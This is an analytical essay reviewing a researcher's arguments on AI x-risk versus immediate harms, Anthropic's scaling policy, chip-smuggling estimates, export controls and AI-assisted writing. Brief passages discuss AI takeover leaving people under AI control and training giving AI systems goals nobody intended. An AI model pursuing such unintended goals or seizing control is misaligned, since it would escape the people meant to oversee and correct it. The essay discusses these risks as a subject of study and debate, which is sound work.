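Their paper usefully separates the steps of the argument, but it does not independently confirm Grunewald's result, because it relies partly on the same data. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote it, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter calling for a pause.

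### Whether the dispute is really about the size of the risks

After reviewing this evidence, Grunewald concluded that the question was not important. Grunewald argued that critics of x-risk object to it because they think it is unreal or unknowable, not because it lies in the future. If someone could prove a chance above 10% that everyone would die within a few decades, everybody would agree to make it a priority. If the risk were certainly tiny, it would deserve no more place in policy debates than the Mayan doomsday. Grunewald therefore thought it better to contrast grounded risks with speculative ones than current harms with future ones, and to debate how likely and how large each risk is. Grunewald added that AI ethics writers seldom estimated the size of the harms they described.

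The Noema essay fits this diagnosis, since most of it argues that extinction by AI is very unlikely. An exchange under another EA Forum post also fits. The post compared the distraction claim to saying that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption. A commenter replied that, to someone who finds x-risk absurd, the better comparison is with talk of demons possessing the police.

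The question of distraction would still matter even if people agreed on the odds. Two people who both put the risk of extinction at 5% could disagree about how a regulator with a small staff should divide its time, and it would then matter a great deal whether work on one problem helps or hurts work on the other, so Grunewald's data are more useful than the essay's conclusion allowed.

Ryan Carey replied that the essay had missed that at least a few prominent critics were motivated mainly by politics. Carey argued that these critics see AI as an instrument of oppression, and that a danger which could kill everyone equally doesn't fit that view. Another reader objected that the same people would support action against nuclear war and extreme climate change. Carey answered that politics came first on those issues too. Daniel Friedrich found this "an extremely unnatural thought process", and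 thought people more often relied on rules of thumb, such as that the powerful draw attention away from their own power. Carey offered no evidence about what the named critics thought, and the explanation is hard to test if support for action on one extinction risk and rejection of another both count in its favor.

Ryan Greenblatt made a narrower objection to Grunewald's statement that an existential catastrophe from AI "involves the death of everyone". He pointed out that an AI takeover might leave many people alive, and that misuse of AI could be catastrophic without killing everybody. He was right, and the definition in Grunewald's footnote covers more than extinction. The correction makes the hoped-for agreement a little harder to reach, because nearly everyone ranks preventing the death of all humans as a priority, but people may disagree about how bad it would be to survive under AI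 control.

### The survey experiments

Grunewald could only observe what happened in 2023. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the US, with 1,500 in the UK. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

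The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
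| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Whichever headlines they saw, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Reading about extinction made them think AI more capable of causing it and, if anything, made them slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception was Study 2, where worry about immediate harms fell by 0.42, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The fall did not recur in the larger Study 3, so it may well have been chance. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, since its participants were all American and rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. Rating a list that includes job losses and bias may itself remind people of those harms.

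This is much better evidence than Google searches because the researchers randomly assigned what people read. It also tests a narrower claim, because people can raise their ratings of two dangers at once, but a foundation can't spend the same money twice. Someone who still rates bias as serious may hear less about it, and reading five headlines in one sitting can't show the effects of years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

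When the paper was published, Narayanan, one of the critics whose followers Grunewald had counted, admitted having been wrong about distraction and said the change of mind had come more than a year earlier. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes the admission, which covers policy as well as public opinion. Narayanan thought that, since Biden's order, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to work together. This is one informed observer's judgment, but that observer had previously believed the opposite. The same post argues that the harm is now to AI safety, because hostility to AI ethics makes it harder to get US politicians to listen to warnings about extinction.

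President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. This ended its provisions on safety as well as those on civil rights, privacy and workers, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. Agencies had already finished much of the work, and an industry representative expected the finished parts to stay in place unless agencies replaced them, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The revocation doesn't undo Grunewald's point that the order's drafters had addressed both kinds of concern, but the main policy example of this lasted less than fifteen months.

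### Control AI and Anthropic's promise to pause

The UK summit also set off an argument about AI companies' promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The policy dealt with the more extreme risks and described this as complementary to Anthropic's work on misinformation and bias.

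Control AI, a campaign group formed shortly before the summit, wanted to stop governments from endorsing responsible scaling policies. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group maintains that these policies would really let companies scale up their models "without limits or guardrails". Grunewald objected in a comment that November that the group had misdescribed Anthropic's policy. Grunewald was not defending responsible scaling policies in general and had no settled view on them.

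The objection was sound as a reading of the text, because a commitment to stop at a threshold is a limit, but the limit had an exception. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the second version widened this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

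In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk, but turned many of the stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself.

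Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more favorably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Grunewald was still right about what the 2023 policy contained, but Control AI's suspicion that such policies wouldn't hold companies back looks considerably better supported now than it did then.

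## 2023 to 2026: chip smuggling, export controls and AI-written text

One of Grunewald's least accurate forecasts was about their own professional field. Two months before the essay on distraction, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for IAPS, that hundreds of controlled AI chips were reaching China that year. They also estimated that if smugglers aimed for large quantities and the US took no new measures against them, they could move 5,500 chips in 2025, with about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. At the time, a leading AI company used tens of thousands of chips.

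The 2025 figure rested partly on two scenarios. In one, shell companies place many small orders with distributors. This scenario gave an estimate of 1,500 chips. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies in Southeast Asia, buy servers in bulk, rent out a few and send the rest to China under false labels. Grunewald and Aird assumed about two such companies, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80% of them, with 2% lost on the way. Those central values multiply to about 12,500 chips, and the full ranges gave 14,000. The overall estimate was lower than this partly because Grunewald and Aird had "a general sense" that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks from afar.

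Later estimates are far higher. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank CNAS, puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000. They multiplied the number of vendors selling controlled chips in China (38 to 150) by the number each sold in a year (204 to 12,000). Multiplying the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, gives 120,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines a similar model with an estimate based on cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that buyers outside China sent chips on to China, or that chips are missing from the buyers' data centers. It adjusts the total from these cases for possibly false or overstated allegations and for undetected smuggling.

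| Date of estimate | Year it covers | Chips smuggled | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2023 | hundreds | 25 to 5,000 (95%) |
| October 2023 | 2025, if smugglers tried | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 (95%) |
| June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 (90%) |
| April 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 (90%) |
| April 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 (90%) |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about 50 times the forecast and above the top of the forecast's interval. The later estimates aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI borrowed the vendor model from Grunewald and Fist. But the public allegations alone add up to about 157,000 chips over 2024 and 2025. Even if a large share of them are false, the forecast was much too low.

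The estimate of "hundreds" for 2023 is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have estimated that year properly since. Grunewald and Aird had very little evidence. The best was a Reuters story in which vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China said that small numbers of Nvidia's A100 chips were easy to get, and they also had a video of someone who appeared to own four of the newer H100s. They reasoned that Chinese companies had little need to smuggle while they could legally buy slightly weaker versions of the same chips. The US tightened the controls that same month, which made smuggling more attractive. This helps to explain the growth in 2024, but it doesn't excuse the forecast for 2025, which already assumed that smugglers would try hard.

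Grunewald and Aird were better at foreseeing the method. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. If the other 50,000 went to China, which remains unproven, Megaspeed alone diverted nine times as many chips as the forecast for all of 2025. Grunewald and Aird had expected a front company to avoid orders big enough to make the news.

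Uncertainty about smuggling is also one reason Grunewald distrusts more ambitious models. An EA Forum user complained that nobody was building an input-output model for governing AI compute. Such a model records what each industry buys from the others, so economists can trace how a shortage in one affects the rest. Grunewald doubted that the data exist to build a good one for export controls, but asked to be corrected if this was wrong. Little is known about which Chinese companies rent which chips from which cloud providers, how readily buyers switch to other chips, or how many chips are smuggled. The doubt seems reasonable, since Grunewald and Fist's interval for the number of smuggled chips alone spans a factor of 40.

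### The case for export controls

Smuggling on this scale is an obvious argument against the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites it as one of three reasons that treating US chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated. Grunewald's *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception* concluded instead that a US serious about outcompeting China "needs to strengthen, not weaken, its AI chip export regime".

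Epoch AI's estimates give this position some support. It estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute but only about 3% of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world's compute even with the smuggling. The US can therefore stay far ahead even when smugglers get many chips past the controls. The estimates don't measure how much of that lead the controls caused, and they exclude chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

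*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a Forum post, argued that chips will flow to wherever they earn the most, and that countries gain from using AI rather than from owning the hardware. Grunewald replied that export controls on finished chips could affect Chinese AI models within about two years, and controls on chip-making equipment within about five. Grunewald also expected China to remain without the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, for at least another five years. The post's writer was largely persuaded and added a note saying that export controls probably do matter, though the rest of the argument about chip production stood.

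Timing also matters to critics of the controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* warns that the controls shut US suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let increasingly capable Chinese chips take their place. In March 2023, Grunewald's median date for transformative AI was 2040. On that timeline the drawback is serious, because Chinese chipmakers would have many years to profit from the US suppliers' absence.

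Grunewald gives his safety reasons for the controls mostly in replies to alesziegler, a Forum user who had defended the US decision to loosen them. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the US would license sales to China of the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best.

alesziegler started from the possibility that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is close. In that case the world needs an immediate international pause, and the US and China won't agree to one without trust. The controls damage trust in exactly the field where it is needed. They make sense only to someone confident that superintelligence built in the US would turn out well, and alesziegler found such confidence "wholly unfounded".

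A second, more tentative argument was meant to hold even if superintelligence is a century away. Countries have a reason not to start wars, because aggressors become pariahs and face trade restrictions that other countries don't. The US has now put that kind of restriction on a country that isn't a pariah, so avoiding pariah status is worth less. Another commenter, who works on export controls, objected that governments routinely refuse to sell fighter jets or nuclear technology to rivals. alesziegler thought AI chips were more like steel or oil, which everyone needs, not only armies.

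The same commenter argued that China will agree to a pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing, so the US should give up its advantage only as part of a treaty. alesziegler answered that a deal needs both leverage and trust, and that the US already has plenty of leverage.

Grunewald was more cautious. They granted that easing the controls might be the best policy for someone who wants only a joint pause, though a one-sided concession might also do real harm. But they guessed that most supporters of the controls think such a pause is very unlikely, undesirable or both, and that the controls help a lot without one. A lead would give the US slack that it could, "one can hope", use for safety. Grunewald also thought that superintelligence developed in the US would probably be safer, and that US values are better and would likely show in the AI systems. They pointed to the difference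 between Claude and Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. The comparison suggests that a developer's values affect its product, but both models are American, so it doesn't help much in comparing the US with China.

alesziegler then set out what the US should do instead. It should first try to negotiate an international framework for regulating AI. It should impose export controls only as an explicit response to a Chinese refusal, much as it imposed sanctions on Russia explicitly because of its aggression. Only after a refusal should it try to win the race. If Washington isn't willing to negotiate yet, it is better to prepare the ground and wait than to go straight for dominance. alesziegler could imagine the US securing its lead, regulating its own companies and then offering the world a fair framework, but would choose that plan first only if very sure of it, because the consequences of failure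 could be dire.

In another post, alesziegler added that China is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority in AI, since its government blames technological backwardness for a century of humiliation. Successful controls would then make a deal on equal terms harder to reach, because the US would have a larger lead to give up.

Grunewald replied that an individual, unlike a president, can't try one strategy and then the other. Someone with a little influence on policy has to assume that each strategy might be tried and that different people in government will pursue different ones. Easing the controls could be part of a deal, but it is unclear whether doing it alone makes a deal more likely. It probably makes things worse if no deal comes, and waiting also has a downside.

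Grunewald then named the two points on which they thought the argument turned, and alesziegler mostly agreed with the list:

- **How likely a deal is, and what the controls do without one.** Grunewald thought that a future without a deal was much likelier, and that the controls would be very useful in it. alesziegler didn't think it much likelier. They accepted that controls help a US government trying to secure a lead, but not that they help if safety depends on the leading company alone.
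- **Whether easing the controls would itself change the odds.** Grunewald thought it would hardly do so. alesziegler feared that keeping them would poison later negotiations.

A small calculation shows how the two points interact. Let p be the chance of a deal if the controls stay and d the amount by which easing them raises it. V is how much better a deal is than no deal with the controls in place, and L is what is lost by having eased them if no deal comes. Easing is the better choice if

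dV > (1 − p − d)L

With made-up figures of 10% for p and 2 percentage points for d, V has to be more than 44 times L. Someone who thinks only a pause is likely to prevent extinction might accept that. So even if easing would barely change the odds, Grunewald's case still needs the controls to do a lot of good without a deal, or d to be zero or negative.

There is a little evidence on d. The US lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of it, as Epoch AI notes. This suggests that China didn't see the change as a favor. But alesziegler pointed out that the Trump administration had no interest in a pause, so nobody has yet tried easing the controls to open talks.

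The weakest part of Grunewald's case is his hope that a lead over China would create slack. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, an executive gave competition as a reason, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American. A lead over China does not relieve that pressure unless the US government uses it to regulate all these companies.

### Evolution and the goals of AI

Grunewald's belief that American AI would be safer assumes that developers have some control over the goals their systems develop. In another Forum thread, Grunewald defended an argument that suggests such control is difficult. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people ended up wanting ice cream, artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception. Training could likewise give an AI goals that nobody intended.

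Another user had replied that these failures were predictable. On this view, evolution gave people detectors for things that usually helped them survive and reproduce, such as sweetness, and people will want whatever sets off a detector, even when it brings no benefit. Developers should then be able to predict many of the ways training will go wrong.

Grunewald accepted this for the simple cases but not for the peacock's giant tail, or for poetry, chess, comedy and monasticism. They thought nobody could have predicted these from natural selection, and that this supports the view that a mind's origins are a poor guide to its goals. The detector theory might still show that failures are likely, but not which ones, and Grunewald doubted this would help much in building safer systems.

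Monasticism is a good example because it works directly against having children. But culture took thousands of years to produce monks and chess players, so they are weak evidence about what a single training process will do. Developers can also test a system and retrain it, which evolution could not. The comparison is a reason to expect surprises, but we can't use it to predict how bad they will be.

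If Grunewald is right about unpredictable goals, it matters less which country's values the developers hold. That would also make more plausible alesziegler's guess that superintelligence before 2050 would probably go badly wherever it came from. The two positions are compatible if developers can shape how a system usually behaves but not what a much more capable one would do. Grunewald doesn't discuss the connection.

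### Against writing with AI

In the comment on input-output models, Grunewald also said the post's style made them confident that it was at least partly AI-written, and that they took it less seriously as a result. They explained why in an August 2026 essay, which argues that people should almost never use AI to write a text meant to convey substantive thoughts, whether a research report or a thoughtful email. Grunewald thinks this applies even if people give the AI detailed notes and edit its output, but limits the claim to current models and those expected soon.

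The first reason is that people work out what they think by writing. Grunewald quotes the editor Clara Collier, who often struggles to write a transition between two points and then realizes that they don't belong together. An AI given an outline won't check whether the outline is bad.

The second reason is that AI prose is vague and wrong in ways that are hard to notice. As a test, Grunewald asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph introducing AI chip smuggling, and found eight faults in it. Claude wrote that export controls are "only as strong as their enforcement", which Grunewald thought was either obvious or meaningless. It described AI chips as compact, but smugglers usually move whole servers, which aren't compact, and size hardly matters anyway because they relabel the goods and ship them openly. Claude also wrote that the agency enforcing the controls has a budget and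 staff "better suited to a far smaller problem", though the actual numbers are public and would have been more informative.

Grunewald's most interesting objection is to the paragraph's main figure, Claude's range of tens of thousands to perhaps more than a hundred thousand chips a year. Grunewald called this literally true but misleading, because the low estimates are almost certainly wrong and the real number is probably in the hundreds of thousands. Yet the range closely resembles the lower part of the interval that Grunewald and Fist published in 2025. Claude repeated the spread of estimates without judging which to believe, a mistake that a careful non-expert could easily have made.

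Grunewald would answer that people notice where they are confused when they write a paragraph, but not when they read a fluent one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Grunewald quotes, makes a related point that experts can easily nod along to words already on the page and let an approximate one pass. This is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. Grunewald gave Claude only one line of instruction, so the paragraph is poor evidence about texts made from detailed notes, which Grunewald also rejects. Grunewald also didn't look for faults in a comparable paragraph by a human writer.

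The third reason is that readers give a text their attention because they believe the writer has thought about it. Grunewald considers it rude to send people AI prose and misleading to send it without a label, like sending a very sloppy draft and hiding that it is sloppy.

Grunewald still accepts many uses of AI, including transcription, data analysis, searching, brainstorming and comments on drafts. An AI may even rewrite a passage for clarity if a person deliberately accepts or rejects each change. Translation from one's native language can also be fine, preferably with disclosure, but Grunewald disagrees that people who struggle with English may have an AI write for them. Writers may also include an AI's claim that they haven't checked closely if they say where it came from.

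The permission to rewrite passages is hard to separate from the ban. Someone who has an AI redo every paragraph and approves each change ends up with a largely AI-written text, and approving changes is the kind of nodding along that Schwitzgebel warns about. But a total ban would also have drawbacks. In a debate about a stricter essay, which rejected even suggestions for single sentences, one writer described asking Claude to improve an unclear sentence. All the suggestions were bad, which made the writer see that the idea was muddled and delete the sentence. The writer also remembered a teacher who crossed out a few redundant words in a summary, which made the other redundant words easy to find. Both cases suggest that AI suggestions can prompt thinking as well as replace it, at least for someone who has already tried to write the passage.

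Labels have a problem too, because anyone who uses AI has a strong reason to leave them off. Grunewald says that readers will skip a text labeled as AI-written, and that they are right to do so. Without labels, readers have to judge by style, as Grunewald did with the post on input-output models. Grunewald also answered that post's argument, but a reader who judges only by style will sometimes dismiss a good argument, or one that a person wrote.

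Grunewald makes no exception for urgent work such as policy memos about AI. They doubt that AI speeds up their own writing much, and think it saves time only by lowering quality. In their view, Washington already has more reports than anyone reads, but policymakers lack accurate and thoughtful analysis.
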